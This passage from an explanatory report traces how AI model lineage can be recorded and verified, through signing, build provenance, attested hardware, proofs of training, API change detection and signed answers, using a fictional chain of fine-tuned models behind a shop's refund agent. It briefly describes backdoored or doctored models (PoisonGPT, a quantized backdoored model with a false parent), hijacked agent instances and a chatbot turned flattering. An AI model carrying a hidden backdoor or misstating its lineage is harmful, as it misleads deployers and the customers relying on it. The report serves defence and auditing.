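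In CycloneDX or SPDX, Tillwise can give the private checkpoint an entry with a name, a date and a hash, and continue the chain to Alder-Chat. Tillwise doesn't have to release the weights or disclose what was in the manuals, but the hash commits it to one particular file. If Parcel Desk starts quoting another shop's prices, an investigator can ask for the checkpoint and use the hash to confirm that Tillwise has handed over the right one.

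Whether Hugging Face can link a model to an agent depends on who runs the agent. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* advises developers to have their demos download the model from its repository, so that the site can link the two. Kestrel runs Parcel Desk on its own servers, so the link would not appear on the site. An inventory format such as CycloneDX suits this case better. Kestrel could use it to list Alder-Shop-Q4 as a component of Parcel Desk. It could also list the payment system as a *service*, the CycloneDX term for an outside interface that the software calls, and describe which data goes where.

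No current format describes an agent very fully. The G7 group considered an element for a system's level of autonomy, which would have helped readers judge how much damage a compromised system could do. For Parcel Desk, it would have recorded whether the system can pay refunds or only suggest them. The group left the element out, partly because individual countries may deal with autonomy in their own safety rules. CycloneDX is advertising a version 2.0 "Built for the Agentic Era", with verified intentions for coding agents.

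Software can convert a record from one format to another, but it cannot add what the original author left out. Rajbahadur and colleagues report that in a 2024 trial at a multinational software company, web scraping and interfaces such as Hugging Face's filled in 40% of the fields for other organizations' models. If Kestrel generates its AIBOM for Alder-Shop-Q4 this way, the converter will find `tillwise/alder-shop` on the card and list it as an ancestor. It may then add that repository's current hash to the entry. If Tillwise has replaced the weights since June, the record will be valid but the hash will identify the wrong parent.

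## How can a lineage record be tied to the actual weights?

The contents of a `base_model` field don't depend on the weights next to it, so a record that names the wrong parent looks normal. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) calls it a core gap that developers rarely use cryptography to bind their claims about training and release to the files those claims describe.

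A reader needs to know that the record is about this exact file, and who wrote it. Hashes and signatures can establish both with little effort. Checking that the record is true is much harder, and most of the demanding techniques below exist for that purpose.

### Hashes, signatures and a public log

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is the Open Source Security Foundation's open format for signing models. The foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of the software in April 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) set out the format two months later.

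A model is usually several files. Suppose Alder-Shop has four. The software hashes each one and writes a list, called a *manifest* (hashes again cut to eight characters):

```
weights-1.safetensors   4f8a11c6
weights-2.safetensors   d03be927
config.json             81c5fa70
tokenizer.json          2e6d94b8
```

Hashing the manifest gives a single *root hash* for the whole model, here a2570e6d, the value that stood for Alder-Shop in the JSON record. Changing one weight changes one line of the manifest and therefore the root hash. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches a given hash. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) explains that listing each file on its own line lets a computer hash the files in parallel and lets a user who needs only some of them check only those.

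An attacker who replaces the weights can also replace the manifest to match, so the developer signs the manifest. The developer uses a private key to compute a digital signature, σ = Sign(private key, manifest). Anyone with the matching public key can run Verify(public key, manifest, σ), which succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed that exact manifest. OMS uses one signature for the whole list of files. If Tillwise signed each file separately, someone could combine June's configuration with July's weights and every signature would still be valid.

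That leaves the keys. A user has to know that a public key really belongs to Tillwise, and a thief with the private key can sign anything. OMS accepts ordinary keys and company certificates, but Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends keys that hardly anyone has time to steal. (Sigstore is an open-source signing service.) Its procedure goes like this:

1. Tillwise's training job proves its identity with a login token.
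2. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that links a public key to that identity. It lasts just long enough to sign one model.
3. The job signs the manifest.
4. The signature and certificate go into a public log, which returns a proof that it holds them.
5. Tillwise uploads the certificate and the proof with the model.

The log is append-only, so its operator can add entries but can't change old ones without leaving evidence. Such logs typically use a *Merkle tree*. The software hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until only one hash, the root, remains. Proving that an entry is in a log of n entries takes about log₂ n hashes, or 30 for a billion entries. Anyone who saved an earlier root can detect changes to the entries it covers.

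The log entry also lets people verify the signature long after the certificate has expired. If an employee signs a backdoored model in Tillwise's name, anyone can see the entry, but this only helps if someone at Tillwise is watching the log.

To check Alder-Shop, mossbank gives the software the files, the signature and the signer's expected identity. The software verifies the signature, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the signed hashes, according to the documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*. The expected identity is easy to overlook, but only that check would catch an attacker who signed a tampered copy using a genuine certificate in their own name.

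The Coalition for Secure AI advises developers to sign models as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter the weights before publication. It advises users to verify the signature just before they load the model. NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. By contrast, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) noted in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that users of open hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle had no indication that an uploaded model matched what its developer had trained.

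According to the Coalition for Secure AI, a signature ties a claim to an identity, and the reader decides whether to trust that identity. If the claim turns out to be false, the reader trusts the signer less next time. That is a reasonable deterrent for NVIDIA but a weak one for a volunteer called mossbank, who can come back next week under another name.

### Why a child's signature can't vouch for its parent

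Brevik's fine-tuning changed the weights of Alder-Norsk, so Alder-Chat's weight files have new hashes. Flipping one bit of a file changes about half the bits of its SHA-256 hash. The hashes of two models that differ in a single weight are therefore as different as those of two unrelated models, and c0449ea1 can't be calculated from 19d8f35c. Corrin's signature on Alder-Base fails verification on every descendant, as it should, because Corrin never approved those files.

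Unchanged files keep their hashes. Brevik may well have left the tokenizer unchanged, but a shared tokenizer isn't evidence of descent. Separate adapters are more useful because they leave the base model's weights unchanged. If Tillwise had published its LoRA as a separate file alongside the original Alder-Chat weights, anyone could have matched those weights to Brevik's signed manifest. Tillwise merged the adapter instead, so the weights it published don't match the manifest.

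Somebody therefore has to state the link to the parent, and people who work on the standards disagree about how closely to tie that statement to the signature. The Coalition for Secure AI lists "signature chaining", with verifiable relationships between a model and the models it depends on, as the second of three maturity levels. The opposing view is that the child's signature should be completely independent. Under this approach, Brevik would verify Halden's signature before training, and its own signature would cover only the new files.

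*OMS model signature and other attestations*, by a developer who posts as ralphbean, gives a practical reason for keeping the signature narrow. An *attestation* is a signed statement about a file or a process, and a model accumulates more of them over its life, such as security scans and test results. If the model's signature covered the file containing them, adding a scan next year would invalidate the signature. With a narrow signature, however, someone can delete a signed lineage record and the model will still verify. ralphbean leaves that to the user's own policy. Kestrel, for example, could refuse any model without a lineage record from a signer it trusts.

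*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an Internet-Draft that was due to expire on 2 October 2026, instead proposes a chain in which every signed record contains the hash of the one before it. For Alder-Shop-Q4, mossbank would sign a statement containing the hashes of Alder-Shop and the quantization tool, along with the rounding error in each layer. An unusually large error could be a sign of tampering. Nobody could then edit an earlier record without breaking the links after it. But including Tillwise's hash shows only that mossbank knew the hash, which it could have copied from a web page before quantizing something else.

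### Fine-tuning as a software build

OMS and several related tools use in-toto, a format designed for recording the steps of a software supply chain. An in-toto statement has a *subject* (the file it is about) and a *predicate* (the claim about that file). In *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, ralphbean proposes tying records to the weights by giving every statement about a model the same subject, the model's root hash. If Tillwise signs its bill of materials with a2570e6d as the subject, attaching it to another model would create a visible mismatch.

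SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording how someone built a piece of software. Fine-tuning fits it quite well, much as it fits SPDX's `Build`: the base model and the dataset are the inputs, and the new weights are the output. Under SLSA's schema for build provenance, Brevik's statement might look like this, with plain names where a real file would have web addresses:

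```json
{
  "subject": [{"name": "alder-chat",
               "digest": {"sha256": "19d8f35c"}}],
  "predicateType": "SLSA build provenance v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "supervised-fine-tuning",
      "externalParameters": {"epochs": 3},
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        {"name": "alder-norsk",
         "digest": {"sha256": "c0449ea1"}},
        {"name": "example-replies",
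         "digest": {"sha256": "5b90d7f4"}}]},
    "runDetails": {"builder": {"id": "brevik-training-service"}}
  }
}
```

A program can write this statement without Brevik's help, which is the main advantage over a record that someone types. If Brevik rents a training service, the service can hash each file as the job loads it and sign the result with a key that Brevik doesn't hold. Brevik would then have to subvert or deceive the service to lie about the parent model. If the training runs on Brevik's own machines, the statement is still only Brevik's own claim.

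People disagree about whether the parent belongs in `resolvedDependencies`. Some think the build statement should cover how a model was made and the bill of materials what went into it, so the parent should go in the bill of materials, under SPDX's `descendantOf` or CycloneDX's `ancestors`. Others think a base model is an input to the training run like any other, so it should be listed among the dependencies. In *Relationship between resolvedDependencies and an SBOM*, ralphbean raises the same issue for ordinary software, asking whether the build statement should contain everything in the bill of materials or none of it.

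SLSA defines build dependencies as artifacts "needed at build time", a definition ralphbean quotes. The parent model fits that definition because fine-tuning requires it. The parent should probably be listed in both the bill of materials and the build statement. The bill of materials is easier to find and search, and the build statement can come from a machine that handled the file. Listing the parent in both also lets readers check whether the two records disagree.

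Neither document has to be complete, though. The same passage of SLSA describes completeness as "best effort", at least up to level 3 of its build requirements, so a build statement that leaves out a parent can still conform.

A build statement also covers only one step. Tillwise's statement names Alder-Chat but doesn't show that anyone checked where Alder-Chat came from. SLSA's draft dependency track, written with software packages in mind, would help by recording what an organization checked when it took in a file from outside. At level 3 the record must have an `upstreamProvenance` entry, where Tillwise would state whether Brevik had published build provenance and whether Tillwise had verified it. "Unavailable" and "not-attempted" are separate permitted answers, so a chain with a gap can still pass at level 3, but a reader can see the gap and who left it.

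### C2PA's guidance for models

C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, writes a standard for signed histories of photographs and videos. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends the standard to AI models. The signed manifest lists a model's parent as an *ingredient*. A fine-tuned model has two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset, and each can have its own hash and signed history.

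A LoRA adapter gets the same two ingredients. When someone runs the adapter with its base model, C2PA allows the pair to be described as either one fine-tuned model or an ensemble of two models. The ensemble description is clearer to a reader who doesn't know that an adapter can't work alone, but it lists the base model twice. C2PA had no guidance yet on representing ensembles, so describing the pair as one fine-tuned model is safer for now.

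C2PA recommends that developers treat each training checkpoint as a separate model, with the previous checkpoint and the training data as its ingredients. Two releases that split from the same checkpoint can then be traced to it. A developer who has no intermediate checkpoints, or won't release anything based on them, can record only the final model. If Tillwise had followed the checkpoint recommendation when it repaired the refund policy, the June and July versions of Alder-Shop would have had separate manifests, and mossbank's copy could have pointed to the right one.

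A record in any of these formats can be false. Signing a manifest doesn't prevent Tillwise from naming the wrong base model in it.

### Hardware that reports what it ran

One way to avoid relying on the developer's word is to have the computer produce the evidence. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner can't read or alter from outside. When a program starts there, the hardware hashes its code and signs the hash with a key that the owner can't extract. A reader elsewhere can then check the signature to verify which program ran.

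*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a prototype built at Intel. Its software runs beside the training job and hashes every input and output file. When the job ends, the software signs a record of the inputs, the outputs and the state of the machine, and sends it to a public log. Each record contains the hashes of the records for the job's inputs, so the steps form a chain. A verifier checks the signatures and file hashes, then checks that the expected software ran on protected hardware, and finally follows the chain as far back as its policy requires.

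If Brevik paid a contractor to do the fine-tuning, Atlas could show that the contractor ran the agreed script on Alder-Norsk and the right dataset, and didn't cut the training short to save money. Someone would still have to check the script for malicious code, because the hardware would measure a script that plants a backdoor just as accurately as any other.

The measured overhead is low. Spoczynski and colleagues found less than 8% extra training time in preliminary tests, which included fine-tuning BERT, a small language model from 2018. They also cite a separate experiment in which overhead stayed below 10% for models such as Llama 2. Hardware was a bigger limitation, because their prototype relied on Intel processors, while most large models train on graphics chips (GPUs). In early 2025, they still listed GPU attestation as a difficulty. Protected GPUs exist, and Sharif's draft uses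 an NVIDIA H100 in its example deployment, but a test on a small model isn't enough to determine the overhead for a training run spread over thousands of chips.

The method also moves trust to the chip maker. Spoczynski and colleagues assume that the hardware has no known vulnerabilities, and they exclude physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as timing or power use. Excluding physical attacks matters because a company that attests to training in its own building has physical access to the machines.

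### Proofs of training

Cryptography can in principle remove the need to trust either the developer or the chip. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a reader that someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the private data in it. One simple step of training changes the weights θ according to

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ; xₜ),

where xₜ is a batch of training data, L is the loss and η is the learning rate. The developer publishes a *commitment* to each set of weights, a short value that fixes the weights but doesn't reveal them. It then proves that the equation holds between one commitment and the next. A chain of such proofs runs from θ₀ to the finished model. If the developer also shows that θ₀ is the published parent, the proof establishes descent itself, which no signature can do.

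The difficulty is the time needed to compute the proofs. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system that proves full training steps, needed 882 seconds per step for an image classifier with 10.1 million weights. Alder-Base has about 800 times as many weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, which is a very rough assumption, each step would take about eight days, and pretraining takes many thousands of steps. Liang and colleagues call proving every step impractical for large language models with current techniques.

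Proving adapter training takes much less computation because most of the weights stay frozen. Liao, Wang and colleagues (*zkLoRA*, 2025) proved LoRA training steps for models of up to 13 billion weights on a single GPU. A step with one training example took 122 to 249 seconds to prove, depending on the model, plus 156 to 554 seconds for the commitments. Checking the proof took less than four seconds. At the speed of the smallest model (3 billion weights), 10,000 such steps would take about 32 days, although several machines could share the work.

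*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 seconds per step for a rank-8 adapter and 2,048 tokens, and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. At 16.8 seconds per step, 10,000 steps would take about two days. The final proof was 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop could check it in about a fifth of a second. This is starting to look practical for a company that trains one valuable adapter a month.

Liang and colleagues reduce proving time by proving how well a finished model performs rather than how it was trained. The developer commits to a model, an auditor then picks test texts, and the developer proves the model's score on them. Because the auditor chooses the texts after the commitment, the developer can't tune the model to pass. By adding up benchmarks of the separate operations, they estimate that the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds at 13 billion,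 however long the training took. The paper's title includes "proof of training", but the result isn't evidence of ancestry, since Alder-Shop could pass the same test whether it came from Alder-Chat or from a rival's model. Liang and colleagues warn against reading it as a guarantee of provenance.

Matching a proof to a released file can also be difficult, because these proof systems work with integers, while training normally uses floating-point numbers. Liang and colleagues prove their results for a copy of the weights rounded to integers, so a careful buyer would want evidence that the copy and the download are the same model.

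For the Alder chain, the best available evidence differs from step to step. Tillwise could prove its LoRA training, though this would take considerable resources. Halden and Brevik changed all the weights of an 8-billion-weight model, so attested hardware is their realistic option. Mossbank's step needs neither a proof nor attested hardware, because anyone can repeat it.

### Four ways the chain can go wrong

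| What goes wrong | What detects it | What misses it |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker alters the weights of Alder-Shop-Q4 | File hashes with mossbank's signature | A signature on the record alone, if nobody hashes the weights |
| A reseller edits Brevik's record to remove Quill | Brevik's signature on the record | A signature on the weights alone |
| Tillwise mixes in a second model and doesn't list it | Attested hardware or a proof, if it covers every step up to release | Hashes and signatures |
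| Mossbank names the wrong parent | Repeating the quantization | Hashes and signatures |

If the file has been altered, Kestrel's hash of the download won't match e61b07d4. If the attacker has signed the altered copy, the signer's identity won't be mossbank's. Google (2023) argued that signing would have helped in the case of PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which researchers uploaded a doctored model under a name much like the original developer's. The tampered model would either have failed verification or led back to whoever signed it. An attacker who has taken over mossbank's login is harder to catch, because they can sign as mossbank and verification succeeds. The remaining clues are an unfamiliar entry in the public log and any hash that Kestrel saved earlier.

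Suppose the reseller wants to hide Quill's terms of service from a customer. If it edits the record, Brevik's signature will no longer verify. It could instead delete the whole record, which a signature check wouldn't catch, so the customer needs a rule against accepting models without a record. Brevik could also remove Quill from the record and sign the new version, which would verify. Anyone who had kept the old version could still show that Brevik once signed it, and the log would show when.

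**An omitted parent.** Suppose Tillwise averages its model's weights with those of Rowan, whose licence forbids commercial use, but lists only Alder-Chat as a parent. Everything in the record is true, but the record is incomplete. A training service that hashes each file it loads would detect Rowan, unless Tillwise did the averaging elsewhere afterwards. The released file would then not match the output the service signed, and Tillwise would have to explain the difference. A proof that the released weights came from Alder-Chat and one LoRA run would rule out any contribution from Rowan.

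None of these methods can detect a teacher model missing from the record. If Brevik omits Quill, the example replies appear only as a text file with a hash. The hardware report and the proof will both confirm that Brevik trained on that file, but neither will show who wrote the text.

**A falsely named parent.** Mossbank quantizes a backdoored model and names Alder-Shop as the source, with the right hash. Tillwise's signature on Alder-Shop and mossbank's signature on Alder-Shop-Q4 are both genuine, but the link between the two models is false. Kestrel can catch this by downloading Alder-Shop and quantizing it with the same tool and settings. If the record is true, the result should match Alder-Shop-Q4 exactly or almost exactly. This check takes very little compute compared with training.

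An investigator could repeat the fine-tuning to check whether Brevik lied about starting from Alder-Norsk, but that would mean paying for the training again. The copy probably wouldn't match exactly, since GPUs can add numbers in a different order from one run to the next and the small differences build up. Liang and colleagues mention research that controls this variation so that an auditor can replay a training run, but the auditor still needs the data and comparable computing power. If Brevik won't hand over the data and has no attestation or proof, investigators have to look for traces of the parent model in the weights themselves.

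## How can a record show which model a running agent uses?

In the Alder record, a single line, `runs_on`, connects Parcel Desk to its model, giving the hash e61b07d4 and the date 31 August 2026. This is the least reliable link in the record because it can become false later. The other links describe past events, such as Halden's training run in March, so later changes can't make them false. Kestrel can make `runs_on` false by restarting Parcel Desk with a different model file, which takes a minute or two and leaves the customer's chat window looking the same.

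Kestrel at least has the file, but many companies that build agents rent a model through an API, which lets them send text to the provider's computers and get text back. Like Brevik with Quill, they have no file to hash and can record only the provider's name for the model.

### One name, several models

A product name is the least precise way to identify an agent's model. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT on 9 July 2026, it started with eligible paid plans and excluded free users (OpenAI, 2026), so "ChatGPT" referred to different models for different users at the same time.

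The model behind a name in a developer's code can also change. An *alias* is a name that the provider can point at a new model at any time. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company released the alias `chat-latest` on 28 May and updated the model behind it on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. An agent that called `chat-latest` from June to the end of October ran on four versions, even if its developer changed nothing.

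The usual remedy is a *snapshot*, a name that the provider promises to keep fixed, often with a date in it, such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. OpenAI says on its *GPT-6 Astra* model page that snapshots lock in one version so that its behaviour stays consistent. But the only snapshot listed there is `gpt-6-astra`, which is also the alias. If OpenAI points the alias at a newer version, a record that contains only that name will be ambiguous.

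A model's name can stay fixed while the system around its weights changes. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna encode images without changing either name, and it advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. An agent that judges damage claims from photographs of shoes could have decided the same claim differently on the 24th and the 26th.

OpenAI announced that change with a date, which an investigator needs, but such dates can be hard to find. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a developer asked when `gpt-4o` had started pointing to the August 2024 snapshot. One reply listed the snapshot behind each alias but not when the alias had started pointing to it. On Google's forum, another developer asked *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?* after results became less consistent even though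 the settings hadn't changed since April. The inconsistency doesn't prove that Google swapped the model, but the developer had no obvious way to find out except to ask.

### Detecting a change from outside

Providers have reasons to change models quietly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions that some might serve quantized copies to save money, switch to lighter models at busy times, or choose a model based on the question.

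Their method for catching changes uses log probabilities. A language model gives every possible next token (a piece of text) a probability, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token back, and repeat this to get a batch of answers. Later they collect a second batch. If āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the two batches, and n is the number of tokens seen, they compute

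S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|.

Log probabilities vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so S, the difference between the two batches of answers, is never exactly zero. To judge whether S is too large, the test shuffles the answers between the batches many times and counts how often the shuffled batches differ by at least as much as the original ones. If that rarely happens, the model or something around it has probably changed.

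The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for an earlier method that compares whole answers. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints (addresses that each serve one model) at ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found nine likely changes across 14 endpoints at Fireworks, 11 across 71 at Chutes, and two across four at Microsoft's Azure.

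New software or different graphics chips can also raise S, and the test can't distinguish them from new weights, so these figures don't show that anyone deceived customers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning, quantization, distillation, further reinforcement learning and new instructions among the possible changes to a deployed model. Each would need a different entry in a lineage record, so an alarm is a reason to ask the provider for an entry, not a substitute for one. The method also needs an API that returns log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them, and GPT-6 Astra does not.

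A provider that bills for one model but sends only some requests to a cheaper one is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test for this. Honest providers also alter the text, for example through hidden default instructions or a different temperature (a setting for how random the answers are). These settings mostly shift a whole batch of answers, while a substitute model adds individual answers that remain unlikely under the advertised model, which the test detects. The test can expose a dishonest provider with fairly few queries, but it is less reliable for deciding which model wrote a particular answer, since the advertised model sometimes gives unlikely answers too.

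A developer who buys model access from a reseller could fill in every field of a lineage record honestly and still name the wrong model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models more cheaply or where the official service isn't available. The services often failed tests of usefulness and safety, and the paper treats model substitution and deceptive claims about the model as separate problems from inconsistency.

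### Instructions, tools and memory

The same weights can behave very differently under different instructions. A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the developer puts before every conversation. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and its maker, xAI, traced this to a modified system prompt. A few weeks earlier, GPT-4o had become excessively flattering after an update, and OpenAI attributed this to changes in training. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses both cases. They look alike to a user, who sees a familiar chatbot suddenly behave oddly under the same name. A lineage record would help with GPT-4o, where the weights had changed, but the Grok case would require a record of the instructions.

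An agent's entry should therefore identify the model as precisely as possible and name whoever serves it. It should also list every model the agent may be routed to, the tools with their versions, and a hash of the instructions, all with start and end dates. The instructions can stay private, like Tillwise's unpublished checkpoint. Parcel Desk's memory of a customer belongs in protected logs because it is personal and changes with every conversation. None of these entries belongs in the `parents` list, which is only for models.

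Suppose that in September Kestrel starts sending some conversations to Nordrack, a fictitious hosting company, whenever its own server is full. Nordrack offers Tillwise's model under the name `alder-shop`. The entry for Parcel Desk could then look like this:

```json
{"id": "kestrel/parcel-desk",
 "deployments": [
   {"from": "2026-08-31", "until": null,
    "runs_on": "e61b07d4", "served_by": "Kestrel Shoes",
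    "instructions": "90ab1c3e",
    "tools": ["order-lookup 2.4", "payments 1.9"]},

   {"from": "2026-09-21", "until": null,
    "runs_on": null, "model_name": "alder-shop",
    "served_by": "Nordrack", "used_when": "overflow",
    "instructions": "90ab1c3e",
    "tools": ["order-lookup 2.4", "payments 1.9"]}
 ]}
```

The second `runs_on` is `null` because Nordrack has given Kestrel a name and no hash.

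### What agent developers disclose

Public information about real agents falls well short of this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, covers 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025, with 45 fields for each. Twelve were chat assistants, five worked in a web browser and 13 were business platforms. The researchers used public documents and developers' corrections and ran no tests of their own.

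The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Gaps were much more common in safety, where 135 of 240 fields were empty. Business platforms had the largest share of empty safety fields, at 66%, and chat assistants had the smallest, at 44%. An empty field doesn't prove that a company skipped the work, and the Index marks "None found" separately from a confirmed "None". But the researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

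Most of the agents relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, though companies incorporated in China made five of the agents, and Chinese developers run their own models. A fault in one of the three families could therefore affect many products at once, but evaluators also have fewer models to study. Knowing the family isn't enough to trace an incident, because each family contains many models and its developer keeps adding more.

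Nine agents let the customer choose between models from different providers. A tenth, HubSpot's Breeze, supports only OpenAI's models and chooses between them automatically. For all ten, the agent's name and the date aren't enough to identify the model. The customer's settings might identify it for the first nine, and a log of automatic choices might identify it for Breeze.

Safety tests often cover a different layer of a system from the one that acts. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* counts 13 agents with frontier levels of autonomy, of which only four disclosed safety evaluations of agentic behaviour: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. These were also the only systems with a system card (a developer's report on testing and risks) for the agent itself. A company that runs a business platform can't foresee every way its customers will use it, and those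 customers can't inspect the underlying model. The record of a deployed agent is usually also split among the companies involved.

### Identifiers for agents

One way to link a running agent to its model's record is to give each running agent an identifier. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies identifiers to *agent instances*. An instance is a model and its supporting software running for a particular user, with its own history, tools and memory. Two Kestrel customers who chat with Parcel Desk at the same time would each have their own instance. If a stranger's message hijacks one instance, Kestrel can shut that one down and leave the other running.

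The identifier could link to further information, such as a system card. *Identity binding* would connect the instance to a person or company accountable for it, without necessarily making that name public. *Certification* would attach claims that someone can verify and later revoke. Chan and colleagues suggest claims about the agent's tools, capabilities, autonomy and handling of sensitive data. A certificate could also include the hash of the underlying model, which isn't among their examples, so that anyone dealing with the agent could look up the model's ancestry.

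Existing identifiers can trace only some of an agent's actions. A login token works for one service, so it can't connect what an agent did on two different websites. Internet addresses change, and several users may share one. An agent can also divide a task among sub-agents it creates, and a common identifier could link their actions back to the original agent.

ChatGPT Agent already signs the requests it sends to websites, and Staufer and colleagues found no other agent in the Index that did. The signature lets a website confirm that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but it doesn't show which model was running.

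Chan and colleagues also warn that people could steal identifiers or use them to pick out agents worth attacking. Certificates can mislead too. They cite evidence that websites with a privacy certificate from TRUSTe, a company that often failed to do the checks it promised, were less trustworthy than websites without one. An agent can also change the day after it is certified, which could make its certificate inaccurate.

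A principle called *traceable identity* addresses that weakness. It is one of ten principles that came out of a May 2026 meeting in Singapore, where scientists, officials and AI companies discussed how to manage the risks of agents. It calls for unique, verifiable identifiers and for credentials that have a limited scope, expire, and can't pass from one agent to another. Model developers should supply verifiable provenance for the underlying model and signal material changes to it, such as fine-tuning or capability upgrades. Either change should trigger a new attestation, and the company that deploys the agent then renews the agent's credentials.

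Under the principle, Tillwise would have had to signal the change when it repaired Alder-Shop in July, and anyone running the new weights would have needed a new attestation. That is the right rule for fine-tuning, but it is harder to decide which other changes are "material". Quantization often has little effect on behaviour even though it changes every weight, whereas one new sentence in the system prompt can have a large effect without changing any weights. It is safer to record every change, which takes almost no effort, and save the laborious re-testing for changes that might matter. The principle is only guidance, and a volunteer like mossbank has no contract with Kestrel that would make anyone follow it.

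### Signing every answer

Renewed credentials show which model Parcel Desk should be running. To show which model wrote a particular answer, someone has to tie the answer to the weights at the moment the model produces it. That is the most ambitious part of Sharif's proposal for attesting a model's whole life cycle. After an attestation of the training data, it works like this:

1. **Weight signature.** The developer hashes the weights and signs the result, along with the model's name and version and the hash of the training-data attestation. For a very large model, the developer hashes each layer and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree.
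2. **Quantization attestation.** If someone quantizes the model, a further signed statement ties the smaller file to the original.
3. **Deployment attestation.** When the host starts the model, it signs a statement with the hash of the loaded weights, a reference to the previous attestation, evidence from the hardware, and a public key made for this deployment.
4. **Signed output.** For each answer, the server hashes the prompt and the answer. It adds the weight hash, the deployment's identifier, the time and a number that it never reuses, then signs everything with the deployment's private key.

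With this in place, a customer could verify who signed an answer and an auditor could follow the references from the answer to the deployment, the weights and the training data, without either having to rely on a name like `alder-shop`.

However, the chain doesn't link a fine-tuned model to its parent. Sharif mentions fine-tuning as an optional stage in a model's life but defines no attestation for it. The weight signature has a field for the training data but none for a parent model. An auditor who started from an answer by Alder-Shop-Q4 would get to Alder-Shop and then to Tillwise's support transcripts, but would not learn that Alder-Chat existed. Adding the parent's weight hash to the signature would fix this.

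A signed answer is also only as trustworthy as the controls on its signing key. Suppose Nordrack loads the right model, publishes its attestation, and then runs a cheaper model and signs the answers with the same key. Every signature would still verify. Preventing this requires protected hardware that holds the key and signs only outputs from the model it measured. The draft has a field for hardware evidence, but it also accepts ordinary secure key storage, which signs whatever the host gives it.

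A trial would probably expose some smaller problems. The signature covers the deployment's identifier and the model's version, but the headers that carry the signature to the customer include neither, so the customer must get them from somewhere else to check the signature. The host should also replace its keys at least monthly, and it normally removes an old key from its public list 30 days later. After that, an investigator needs the host's archive to find the old key.

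None of this is a standard. The Internet-Draft is a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. An individual submitted it as a proposed standard, but it expired after six months, on 2 October 2026, and no later version seems to have followed.

The draft *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, which another draft has since replaced, criticizes the reliance on the serving company's own account to identify the model behind an answer. Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, proposes a signed receipt that binds the model's identity to hashes of the input and output and to evidence from the machine. A later version, valid until 6 January 2027, leaves out attestation for graphics chips and any way to chain receipts, so an agent that calls its model ten times to settle one refund would produce ten separate receipts.

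### Tracing one wrong answer

Until signed answers are common, an investigator has to work from logs. Ezell and colleagues recommend that every incident report give the exact model and system version, links to public documentation, and settings such as the temperature and random seed. For each tool, the report should identify the version, what the agent could do with it, and what access it required. The report can also include logs of the agent's activity, with private details removed.

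Developers and deployers should keep more information than they report, including the complete inputs and outputs of every component, the state of each tool before and after the agent used it, and a change log for every new version of the model.

Suppose that at 15:42 on 14 October 2026, Parcel Desk refuses a customer a refund of 1,900 kroner that Kestrel owes her, and she complains on 20 November. Someone at Kestrel remembers that Tillwise's June weights made the model misstate the refund policy and that mossbank's copy still has the fault, so Alder-Shop-Q4 appears to be the cause.

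The logs show that Kestrel's own server was full at 15:42, so Kestrel sent request r-5571 to Nordrack. Nordrack's log shows that deployment d-204 handled the request and had loaded weights with the hash b3f09a52. That hash matches Tillwise's signed manifest for July, so the answer came from the repaired model. Kestrel then checks the instructions in force that afternoon and finds that an employee who edited them on 12 October typed a return limit of 14 days instead of 30. Rerunning the conversation on the July weights, once with each version of the instructions, would test whether the typing error caused the answer.

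| Entry needed | Who has it | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation, with its time and request number | Kestrel | Nobody can tell which request led to the refusal |
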